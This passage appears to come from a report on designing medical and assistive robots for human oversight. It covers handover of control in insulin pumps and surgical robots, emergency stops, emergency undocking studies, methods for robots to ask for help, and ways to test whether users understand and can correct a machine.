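If a fault stops normal operation, the device enters a fallback mode. A pump that loses its sensor might continue at a preset rate. The device should tell the user that the mode has changed, why, and what they need to know to take over. The fallback mode must not make taking over harder.

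The amount already delivered matters because insulin keeps working for hours. Suppose the sensor fails and a finger-prick test gives a glucose level of 12 mmol/L. The user wants to reach 6, and each unit of insulin lowers the level by 2.5, so they calculate a dose of 2.4 units. But if 1.5 units from the automatic mode are still active, they need only 0.9. Taking the full 2.4 would lower their glucose to about 2.3, which is dangerously low. These illustrative numbers assume that nothing else changes.

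Before automatic delivery resumes, the device should also prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand. Otherwise, the software could also add a new dose to insulin that is still active.

Automation can also hide a patient's decline. A ventilator that keeps raising the oxygen supply may hold the patient's blood oxygen steady while their lungs get worse, so the blood-oxygen alarm stays silent. The display should therefore show how much oxygen the ventilator is supplying as well as the patient's blood-oxygen level.

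FDA also wants evidence that these displays work. If a fallback requires the user to respond, the manufacturer should verify that users can respond as expected. If the instructions rely on the user to recognise a danger and intervene, user tests should show that this provides adequate protection. Such testing is a stronger check than confirming that the manual contains a warning.

In February 2026, FDA still listed the 2023 guidance as final. A note added to the front refers manufacturers to the new quality-management rule, which took effect on 2 February 2026. The guidance contains no specific recommendations for machine learning.

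### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers often describe surgical robots on a scale of autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots with new clearances, and classified them on five levels.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
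| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci, for keyhole surgery |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out programmed actions for a particular task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | None |
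| 5, full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0 | None |

Some versions of the scale add a level 0 for no autonomy, including the one in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*.

The count ends in December 2023, but more recent publications report similar findings. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, still cites 86% of cleared robots at level 1. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, also place most robotic surgery at that level. New clearances are not always easy to place on the scale. In June LEM Surgical (2026) announced a second clearance for its spine robot, which can use one arm to steady and track the vertebrae while the other operates. The announcement does not state the robot's level of autonomy.

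Researchers also disagree about which level a given robot belongs to. Gumbs and colleagues put bone-milling robots at level 4, because the machine removes the tissue while the surgeon supervises. Lee and colleagues put one such robot, the TSolution One, at level 3. A buyer who sees a level in a brochure should therefore ask which scale the manufacturer used and what the surgeon still has to do.

Even if a robot's level of autonomy were agreed, the team could not tell from it who has control at a particular moment. With a bone-milling robot, the surgeon approves the plan and registers the position of the patient's bone, the robot mills, and the surgeon takes over again. The robot's level stays the same throughout, but its mode changes, so the team needs to know which mode it is in.

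The FDA may soon say more about what it expects. Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* on 28 September that the agency also planned a workshop on robots with autonomous or remote functions. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

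### A handover in five steps

FDA's recommendations and surgical teams' communication methods suggest a sequence for handing over control. The designer or team should announce the change, state the current condition, confirm who has control, allow time, and check that the handover worked. The following table applies this sequence to an insulin pump whose sensor fails at night.

| Step | What should happen | What can happen without it |
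|---|---|---|
| Announce | An alarm wakes the user and says that automatic delivery has stopped | The user sleeps on while the pump no longer responds to their glucose |
| State the present condition | The screen shows the reason, the last reliable glucose reading, the current rate and the insulin still active | The user takes a dose on top of insulin that is still working |
| Confirm who has control | The user accepts control, and the screen shows that they must now decide on doses | The user waits for the pump to correct their glucose while the pump waits for the user |
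| Allow time | The pump continues at a safe preset rate while the user wakes and tests their glucose | The user hurriedly enters a dose before understanding the problem |
| Verify | The pump checks that it delivered the dose, and the user tests their glucose again later | A blocked tube goes unnoticed until morning |

A person who presses a button to accept control may not be ready to use it, so the machine should maintain its fallback until they have had time to act. If a pump user needs 5 minutes to wake, 3 to test their glucose and 2 to choose a dose, the preset fallback rate must be safe for at least 10 minutes, with a margin for slower users. If nobody responds, the pump should alert someone else and continue the fallback for as long as it is safe.

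A machine can safely hand over control only when the person has enough time to take it. A bone-milling robot can stop its cutter and wait for the surgeon. If an exoskeleton needs its wearer to take over in the middle of a step, the wearer may have less than a second before falling. Its controller should complete the step or lower the wearer safely before handing over control.

The same steps work when a person hands control to a machine. Before starting a robot, a therapist should tell the patient, check the leg's position and the selected mode, confirm that the robot will now lead, and wait until the patient is ready. The robot should then make a small, slow movement so that both people can check that it does what they expect. Otherwise, they might discover a wrong setting only when the robot makes its first full movement.

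### Alarms and lost practice

An announcement is useful only if people still respond to it. In alarm fatigue, people become less responsive because so many alarms require no action. The Therac-25 operator testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's frequent malfunctions. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Staff who had cleared hundreds of malfunction messages without harm would have little reason to treat the next one as an emergency.

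Modern hospital monitors can be even more demanding. In a 2014 study of 461 patients in five intensive care units, Barbara Drew and colleagues found that monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that almost 89% were false. They did not measure how often the alarms led staff to miss a real emergency. *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery*, a 2024 review, notes that equipment alerts and faults also distract surgical teams from their work.

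Designers should remove alarms that require no action and reserve a distinctive signal for transfers of control. The signal should also reflect the worst plausible explanation for a fault. If a radiation machine cannot measure the dose it has just delivered, it should stop until someone has examined the patient, even if most such faults turn out to be harmless.

People also have to remember how to do the task they take back. The FDA warns that skills can decline when automation consistently makes the decisions, but gives no measurements. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control was a little rusty but mostly intact, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

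Some evidence from medicine also suggests that even experienced specialists may lose some of their skill by relying on automation. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the difference, and the software did not control a machine.

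Practice should therefore include decisions as well as physical actions. An insulin pump user could occasionally calculate a dose by hand and compare it with the pump's calculation before delivering anything. A surgical team could rehearse continuing an operation without the robot. The FDA suggests that trainees experience failed automation and missed warnings in simulations, where they can discover how easily they stop checking, without putting a patient at risk.

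## Stopping, correcting and rescuing

Someone who notices that automation has failed needs a way to intervene. A diner might press a switch to correct a robot whose fork is heading for the wrong food. Correction can also go the other way, as when a wheelchair prevents its user from driving off a kerb. In other cases a colleague has to rescue someone, for example by lifting a robot arm off the hand of a worker who may be unable to get free alone. Designers have to plan for each of these cases separately, because a control that helps in one can do harm in another. A stop button can halt a wrong movement, but it can also leave the arm pressing on a trapped hand.

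### Protective and emergency stops

The machine's own safeguards trigger a protective stop, for instance when a scanner detects somebody too close to the bench arm. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. The emergency stop overrides every other command and stays in force until somebody resets the button. Resetting the button must not start the machine, which needs a separate start command. An emergency stop can only back up the other safeguards, because somebody has to notice the danger and be able to reach the button.

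The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so only brakes and friction slow the arm, and it may drift off its path. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to a controlled halt and then lose power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the arm halts, as in the monitored standstill that industrial robots use while a worker is close. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

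### When standing still is dangerous

All of these stops end in a standstill, which suits a robot arm that is holding nothing and touching nothing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that physical actions are not "atomic", meaning that they cannot be cancelled halfway as if they had never begun. In ordinary walking, both feet are on the ground for only about a fifth of the time, so a stop at a random moment would usually catch the walker on one leg. Exoskeleton users walk more slowly and spend longer on both feet, but they face the same danger.

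| Situation | What standstill does | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton in mid-step | Leaves the wearer balancing on one leg | Put the foot down, then lock the joints |
| Surgical instrument gripping a bleeding vessel | Holds back the bleeding but blocks access to the patient | Keep gripping until someone controls the bleeding another way |
| Arm holding a load over a bench | Leaves the load hanging, or drops it if the gripper needs power | Keep the gripper closed and lower the load slowly |
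| Arm pinning a hand | Keeps pressing | Back off until the force is gone |

The last row is easy to underestimate. If a hand has the stiffness of 75,000 N/m used earlier to calculate a speed limit, an arm that has squeezed it by 2 mm presses with 150 N. If the brakes lock in that position, the force remains, but backing off by 2 mm would remove it. The controller should move the arm back the way it came and only as far as necessary, because a longer retreat could trap somebody else.

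The right response to a failure depends on what the machine is doing at that moment. The controller will have difficulty determining this if the failed sensor is the one that detects whether the foot is on the ground. The designer then has to choose a default response that does the least harm in the worst plausible case.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points during a test and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan for ending the action. The advice is meant for factories and has no data to support it, but the test would also suit an exoskeleton worn by a dummy or by a person in a safety harness. Testers who interrupt the machine only at convenient moments will miss important steps.

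### Freeing a trapped person

Brakes usually lock a robot's joints when the power fails. The 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard therefore required that the joints can be moved without drive power in an emergency, by one person alone if practicable. It also required a warning about gravity, since releasing the brake on a shoulder joint can drop the whole arm onto the person underneath. A rescuer should support the arm before releasing the brake.

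A release lever helps only if somebody nearby knows about it. The trapped worker may be unable to reach it, and a visitor may not recognise it. Four adults freed the boy from the chess robot by pulling. Instructions on the arm, next to the lever, would help a rescuer more than a chapter in the manual.

Surgical robots also have manual releases. *Standardising robotic system setup*, an international expert consensus, describes a hexagonal key in the sterile set that opens the tip of an instrument by hand, and a lever for moving the robot's cart during a power failure. It also warns that the cart will not drive away while even one arm is attached to a cannula, the tube through which the instrument enters the body. This may be true even after someone has pulled the cannula out of the patient.

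### Undocking in an emergency

If a patient starts to bleed heavily or has a cardiac arrest during robotic surgery, the team has to get the robot out of the way. For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked 52 people from ten countries, mostly surgeons and their assistants, how to do this. The panel voted anonymously on statements over several rounds, and 37 reached the required 80% agreement.

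Many of the statements concern speech. All 42 people who voted on the question agreed that the surgeon should declare the emergency aloud. The surgeon should also specify which robot arms to remove, and the team should repeat which arm must stay. One arm may be holding a bleeding vessel closed, and removing it by mistake could kill the patient. All 40 people who voted on this point agreed that nobody should remove that arm until the team has another way to control the bleeding.

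If the team cannot control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the instruments should come out immediately. Even then, 41 of the 42 panel members who voted wanted the bedside team to wait for the surgeon's explicit instruction. Agreement was weakest (34 of 41) on whether the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the decision to undock is final, even with the bleeding uncontrolled. The panel never voted on the order of the steps, and only two of its members were anaesthetists, although anaesthetists would lead a resuscitation.

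Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, timed six teams at a Dresden hospital as they responded to a simulated cardiac arrest. A training dummy attached to a robot lay head-down under surgical drapes in a darkened operating theatre. After a few quiet minutes, the monitor showed the arrest. The first run was a surprise. The second followed the same day, after a debriefing and an introduction to an emergency flowchart. The third was unannounced and took place three to five months later, with the teams rearranged.

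| Average time | First run | Third run |
|---|---|---|
| From the emergency to the start of undocking | 18.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Undocking | 29.7 s | 33.0 s |
| From the end of undocking to chest compressions | 19.8 s | 6.0 s |
| From the emergency to chest compressions | 58.2 s | 31.8 s |

(The first three rows do not add up to the last because the third leaves out five runs in which compressions began before undocking had finished.)

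The teams saved time by starting sooner and by beginning compressions promptly once the robot was off, but they got no faster at removing it. The share of teams that switched on the lights rose from a third in the first run to all of them in the third, and the share that properly communicated the emergency rose from a third to 83%. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from coordination, though some of it may reflect repetition.

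Three teams used a da Vinci robot and three used a Hugo. Undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with the da Vinci and 41.0 with the Hugo, but the time to chest compressions did not differ significantly (48.0 and 43.2 seconds). In five of the nine Hugo runs, somebody began compressions after the instruments were out but while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues nevertheless recommend waiting for complete undocking, because everyone can see whether the robot is undocked, whereas an instrument left inside the body is hard to spot.

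They also cite two earlier simulation studies in which training cut the undocking time, from 86 to 25 seconds in the study by Patki and colleagues and from about 110 to 40 seconds in the one by Huser and colleagues. In an earlier study by the Dresden group, routine undocking from real patients took 4.0 minutes with the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes with the Hugo. Because a dummy doesn't bleed, the simulated times are probably close to the best a team could manage.

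### A time budget for a correction

A diner who wants to stop a feeding robot's fork has much less time than a surgical team. As in the earlier warning calculation, the diner must notice the problem, decide and act, and the machine must respond, all before the fork reaches the face. As an illustration, suppose the fork is 3 seconds away, the diner takes 0.7 seconds to decide and 1.5 seconds to press an adapted switch, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop. Those steps take 2.4 seconds, which leaves the diner 0.6 seconds to notice the wrong movement.

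| Case | Recognise | Decide | Act | Stop | Total | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recognition | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 2.9 s | 3.0 s | Stops in time |
| Late recognition | 2.0 s | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 4.4 s | 3.0 s | Fails |
| Late, but the diner only has to release a switch | 2.0 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 3.2 s | 3.0 s | Fails |
| Late, with the fork at half speed | 2.0 s | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 4.4 s | 6.0 s | Stops in time |

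The switch and the brakes are identical in the first two rows. The rows differ only in how soon the diner realises that something is wrong, which depends on what the diner expected the fork to do. Understanding the robot can therefore make a physical safeguard work. Relying on the diner is still risky, because a moment's distraction can use up the 0.1-second margin.

Half speed helps in the last row if the diner takes a fixed time to recognise the mistake. But if the diner recognises it from how far the fork has moved, recognition takes twice as long, 4.0 seconds. The total then rises to 6.4 seconds and the stop fails again. The robot can avoid this problem by waiting at a safe distance for the diner's signal.

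### Pushing, speaking and brain signals

A stop tells the machine that something is wrong but not what to do instead. A worker at the bench can show it by pushing the arm. Many controllers treat a push as a disturbance and return to the planned path once the worker lets go. In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot treat the push as evidence that its planner was pursuing the wrong objective. The planner gives each feature of a path, such as its height above the table, a weight $\theta$ in the cost it tries to minimise. After a push, the weight changes:

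$$\theta_{new}=\theta-\alpha\,(\Phi_{pushed}-\Phi_{planned})$$

Here $\Phi$ measures the feature along each path, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the planner responds. If the planned path scores 3 for height, the pushed path scores 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2 and later paths stay lower. In the user study, the robot performed the task better and people needed less effort. But an accidental bump from an elbow could change the weights too, and a person who cannot use their hands cannot push the robot.

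Spoken instructions can correct a robot without physical contact. In *SRT-H*, a study led from Johns Hopkins University, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a surgical robot around two learned models. The first monitors the operation and generates instructions in words. The second turns these instructions and the camera images into movements of a da Vinci robot's arms. At each step, the first model outputs either the next task, such as placing a clip, or a correction, such as moving the right gripper away.

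The researchers trained the models on about 18,000 short demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some of these, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. *SRT-H* then clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight new gallbladders it was tested on, without a person correcting it. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, people still loaded the clips and changed the tools during the 17 steps, and the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

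Headlines made this sound closer to real surgery than it was. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) describes the subject as "a realistic patient", but the robot worked on pig organs outside the body, with no breathing and no real bleeding. It did only the clipping and cutting, not the whole removal. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

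The study provides even less evidence of how well people can correct such a robot. The robot accepts spoken corrections from a surgeon, such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". But in the recoveries shown on the project's web page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), the corrections came from the robot's own language model. The perfect score therefore shows that the software could correct its own mistakes, but not how often a surgeon's correction would arrive in time and have the intended effect. At 150 words a minute, that nine-word example takes 3.6 seconds to say. Speech is a good way to adjust a slow movement, but the surgeon also needs a pedal or button to stop a dangerous one.

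Brain signals could be a faster way to correct a robot. When people make a mistake or see one, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Human in the collaborative loop* (Pilacinski, Christ and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that use this response to correct robots. In one, an observer watched a robot select objects, and the robot switched to the other target when the software detected the response. When the software misclassified the observer's brain signal, the brain produced a second response that was easier to detect than the first.

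Such a signal would replace the deciding and pressing steps in the time budget, but the person would still have to recognise the problem. If the software took 0.5 seconds to detect the signal, the late case would total $2.0+0.5+0.2=2.7$ seconds, and the stop would succeed. In another experiment, the robot showed its intention before moving, so the observer could react before the robot made a mistake. The software classified these responses correctly 77.57% of the time.

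That accuracy is too low for use during a meal. Suppose 10 of every 100 intended movements are wrong, and the software is equally accurate for right and wrong ones. It would catch about 8 of the 10 mistakes but also interrupt about 20 of the 90 correct movements, so more than two thirds of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Pilacinski and colleagues add that users must wear an electrode cap and need extensive individual training, and that most experiments involved passive observers. They conclude that the technique cannot yet serve as a safety system by itself.

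### Robots that ask for help

When a robot asks before acting, the person does not have to catch its mistake. Deciding when to ask is difficult because language models can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to set the threshold for asking.

A language model lists possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a score. The designer runs this on $N$ calibration cases where the right answer is known. The nonconformity score for each case is 1 minus the score of the right answer. If the designer accepts an error rate of $\epsilon$, the method sorts the nonconformity scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, called $\hat q$. In a new case, the method keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat q$. The robot acts if exactly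 one option remains and asks for help otherwise.

Suppose a feeding arm has nine calibration cases, in which the right food scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. The designer accepts an error rate of 20%. Since $10\times0.8=8$, the eighth-lowest nonconformity score, 0.65, sets the threshold at $1-0.65=0.35$. The diner says "some of that, please", and the model gives potato 0.5, carrot 0.4 and bread 0.1. Potato and carrot both pass, so the arm asks which one. If potato had scored 0.8 and the others less than 0.35, the arm would have picked up the potato.

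This method, called conformal prediction, is useful because its guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor. The right answer will be among the remaining options at least 80% of the time on average, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases. (Nine cases are too few for a reliable threshold; Ren and colleagues used 400.) With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks, the help rate was 67% with one language model and 86% with an older one.

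KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks when sorting toy food with a real robot arm, against a target of 75%. The robot completed 38% when it never asked for help. KnowNo needed help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The kitchen robot selected the right plan 87% of the time but completed 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the movement. The guarantee also depends on people answering correctly. An error rate of 15% or 25% may be tolerable for sorting toys but not for bringing a fork to someone's mouth.

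Several later systems deal with movement. *INSIGHT* (2025) generates requests for help while a vision-language-action model is running. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes unclear requests from tasks the robot cannot do. The software proposes ten movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes that outcome in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the request. If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to steer.

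When a robot arm placed a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene during 6% of the movement with the new method, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its software disagreed. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since a spoken question counted as a single step. However, the method also frees the person from watching constantly, which the percentages do not measure. Its guarantee depends on the predicted outcomes and their descriptions being accurate.

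Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, base the threshold on whole tasks. They try several thresholds, count the failures, and accept a threshold only if a robot exceeding the permitted failure rate would be unlikely to fail so few times. For example, to certify a failure rate of at most 10% from 100 trials with 95% confidence, the robot may fail no more than four times. If the designer tries ten thresholds, the limit for each falls to two failures, because testing more thresholds makes it likelier that one passes by luck. In simulation, average success was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than for a similar system that never asked for help. However, an expert supplied the correct movement whenever the robot asked, and few people have such an expert with them at meals.

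*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies KnowNo's method to objects in a camera image, and the robot checks the candidates with the person until it finds the right one. This method comes closest to what a feeding arm needs at the plate, where the arm can pause until the person answers.

### After a failure

When something goes wrong, the person needs to know how to correct it. In 2021 Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova tested different ways of explaining a household robot's failures to people with no robotics training. People were best at identifying the fault and a solution when the explanation included the circumstances of the failure and what the robot had already done.

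When a feeding arm fails to pick up food, the message "Grasp error" explains almost nothing. A more useful message would give the arm's present state, the cause and the possible next steps: "The fork will stay above the plate. I missed the carrot because it rolled away. Please choose another piece, or ask someone to move the carrot to the rim." The state matters most for safety. The arm should first announce that it will stay still, provided that this is true, because someone who wants to help may reach for the plate before the message ends. If the software has not established the cause, the message should state that the cause is unknown, because a confident guess could send a technician to the wrong part and leave the real fault unrepaired.

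Once an obstacle has gone, a feeding robot's controller should discard the old path and check the scene again, because the plate may have moved or the diner may have leaned forward. It should then announce the next movement, wait for permission and start slowly.

A stop is also evidence about what the person wants. Suppose the arm was 88% sure that the diner wanted potato when the diner pressed the switch. If a diner presses it 60% of the time when the food is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right, perhaps because of a cough, the new probability is

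$$\frac{0.88\times0.1}{0.88\times0.1+0.12\times0.6}=0.55$$

After the diner stops it, the arm should ask the diner what to do next. If the software ignored the stop, the arm would move toward the potato again as soon as the diner allowed it to move, and the diner would again have little time to stop it.

### When the machine overrules the person

An insulin user who means to enter 2.4 units may type 24. A pump with a lower maximum dose will reject the entry, and the user loses only a few seconds. Overriding a person is easy to justify when the machine has reliable information, the harm would be serious, and a needless refusal would be only a minor inconvenience.

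These conditions can be weighed against each other. If $p$ is the probability that the person is right when the two disagree, refusing does less expected harm when

$$(1-p)\,C_{harm}>p\,C_{refusal}$$

Suppose a smart wheelchair's sensors register a drop ahead. If a fall would do 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal to move, the chair should refuse unless the user is right more than 99% of the time. But if the user is trying to escape from a fire, being stuck could do as much harm as a fall, and the chair should refuse only if the user is more likely wrong than right. The chair's software cannot detect the fire, so the user needs a way to override the refusal, such as holding down a second button while the chair moves at walking pace or slower.

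An override is most dangerous when the machine's information is wrong, because the machine then treats the person's corrections as mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands, and 346 people died. A surgeon could face a similar but slower conflict if the patient's leg shifts and the robot keeps holding the saw to the plan. The surgeon cannot tell from the resistance alone whether the robot is preventing a wrong cut or causing one. The screen should show which boundary the saw has reached, and the surgeon must always be able to withdraw the saw.

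A reasonable default is to let the robot refuse a movement that adds speed, force or danger, but not a person's command to stop or withdraw. Gill-Lakhowal makes the related point that a safe action can still be unauthorised. For example, a diner being fed by a robotic arm may not want the fork any closer, and the arm should obey a command to stop even if its sensors detect no danger.

Exoskeletons are an exception to the rule that a robot should stop immediately. A wearer who presses stop in mid-step wants to be safe, but locking the joints at once would make them fall, so the controller should put the foot down first. This may take half a second longer than the wearer expects. Wearers need to learn about this delay before their first walk, or they may mistake it for a fault and throw their weight against the movement.

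## Testing whether people understand and are safer for it

A trainer can explain in a minute why an exoskeleton puts its foot down before it stops. Researchers need a test to find out whether the wearer will keep still when that happens, and a much larger test to find out whether fewer wearers fall.

### Prediction, action and harm

Testers should take three questions in order. Can people say what the machine will do next? Do they act correctly on that knowledge? Do injuries or near misses become rarer? (A near miss is an event that could easily have injured someone but did not, such as a fork that stops a centimetre from an eye.)

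Testing whether people understand the robot doesn't establish whether they will act correctly or whether injuries will fall. A diner may realise that the fork is coming too early but be too slow to press the switch. Other people understand the situation and defer to the machine anyway. Even if people always act correctly, injuries won't fall if they have another cause, such as a gripper that loses power. People who feel well informed may also take more risks, such as leaning closer to the arm.

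Suppose misunderstanding causes half of all injuries with a machine. A new signal lets 90% of the people who would have misunderstood predict the machine's movement, and 80% of those people act in time to avoid injury. Injuries then fall by $0.5\times0.9\times0.8$, or 36%. Reporting only the 90% would greatly overstate how much the signal protects people.

Injuries can also decrease even if people don't understand the robot any better, for example if the manufacturer fits a weaker motor in the same year that it adds a signal light. To measure the light's effect, testers have to compare two versions of the robot that differ only in the light.

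### What to measure

The simplest way to measure understanding is to pause a video or the machine itself, ask the person to predict what will happen next, and record whether the answer is right and how long it took. The tester should compare scores with chance, since a diner who guesses which of three foods the robot will pick up next will be right a third of the time.

Mica Endsley developed a fuller version for flight simulators, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The tester freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays, and asks about all three of her levels. For a feeding arm, the questions might be "What is on the fork?", "Why has the arm stopped?" and "What will it do if you lean forward?" The tester checks the answers against the machine's log. Freezing interrupts the task. Repeated questions also teach people what to watch, so testers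 should vary them. With a real arm, testers should freeze it only when holding still is safe, and never while the fork is in the mouth.

To measure how quickly people notice a problem, testers make the robot do something wrong on purpose and time the response. Planted errors are often harder to notice than their designers expect. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) tried several ways for a guide robot to fail in a virtual building. They had to drop four because people took too long to realise anything was wrong, or never did. Some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. People who never notice the error have no detection time, and leaving them out of the average makes the robot look safer than it is.

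Two error rates describe how well people intervene:

$$\text{missed}=\frac{\text{wrong movements nobody stopped}}{\text{all wrong movements}},\qquad \text{needless}=\frac{\text{right movements somebody stopped}}{\text{all right movements}}$$

Testers need to count both the times a person fails to stop the robot when they should and the times they stop it needlessly. A diner who stops a feeding robot at every bite has no missed stops but can't eat, while one who never uses the switch has no needless stops but also never stops an unsafe bite.

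The same two rates show whether people rely on the machine as much as they should, accepting its correct selections and rejecting its mistakes. Comparing its overall accuracy with how often people accept its selections isn't enough. Suppose an arm selects the right food in 90 of 100 bites, and a diner accepts 90 of its selections. The totals match, but a diner who accepted nine in ten at random would, on average, accept 9 of the 10 mistakes and reject 9 of the 90 correct selections.

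### Comfort and trust ratings

Questionnaires about comfort and trust are cheap to run, and manufacturers like to quote them. They help show whether people will want to keep using a machine, but they cannot replace any of the measures above.

In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants decided whether to believe a person's memory or a family healthcare robot that contradicted it. Those who sided with the robot trusted it more than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also varied how transparent the robot was, but participants' ratings of its transparency did not differ significantly between versions.

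Ratings sometimes match behaviour much better. In the virtual building, Robinette and colleagues found a correlation of 0.745 between people's reports that they trusted the robot and their decisions to use it. If half the people had reported trust and half had used the robot, about one person in eight would still have trusted it without using it or used it without trusting it. A tester cannot know in advance how closely ratings will match behaviour for a new machine.

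Even a perfect match would only show that people who trust a robot use it, not whether they should use it. Robinette and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of several studies and found that a robot's performance had the strongest link with trust of all the factors examined. The correlation was only 0.34, so performance accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust.

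### The Delft rescue team

*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study, is the best direct test of whether understanding a robot improves results. In a simple laptop simulation, 45 people searched for earthquake victims with a robot. The robot could sense when another earthquake was coming and would shelter in a doorway. It had to learn other things, such as that mud would slow it down.

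One group could learn about the robot only by watching and working with it. The other group also received explanations, assignments and prompts to reflect, such as a message in which headquarters asked why the robot was standing still. Afterwards, participants answered questions and marked on maps where they and the robot would go.

| Result | Watching only | With explanations and prompts |
|---|---|---|
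| Knew how to tell that an earthquake was coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| Predicted where the robot would shelter | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Would shelter in a doorway themselves | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
| Average number of times an earthquake hit them | 11.1 or 11.4 (the paper gives both) | 8.5 |
| Mental load, out of 20 | 6.6 | 9.7 |

Many people in the watching group thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. A worker who thinks a paused robot arm has finished makes the same kind of mistake.

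The extra help clearly improved understanding, but van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that it did not improve team performance. The group that received it drove through less mud, but not significantly less. The teams could not be compared on the number of victims saved because every team that finished saved them all. An earlier study by the same research group also found that people understood the robot better but the team did not perform better.

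The result is more encouraging for safety than that conclusion suggests. The better-informed group was hit by about a quarter fewer earthquakes, and this was the only performance measure that improved significantly. It was also the only one that resembles an injury, and the one to which the new knowledge most directly applied. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large, even though the researchers tested several measures. People in the better-informed group were still hit 8.5 times on average, although nearly all of them could mark a safe place on the map by the end. Some of those hits probably came before they had learned what to do.

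The higher mental load could cancel such a benefit in a more demanding task. Participants described the pace as moderate and felt little time pressure, whereas a diner also has to chew and talk. Van den Bosch and colleagues think the load may have come from the learning itself and that longer training might improve performance, but their experiment was too short to test this.

Their participants also filled in a standard questionnaire on working with the robot, and the two groups' ratings did not differ on any scale, including trust. A manufacturer who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

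### Following a faulty robot

Knowing that a machine makes mistakes doesn't always stop people from following it. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known evidence, a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were reading an article, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

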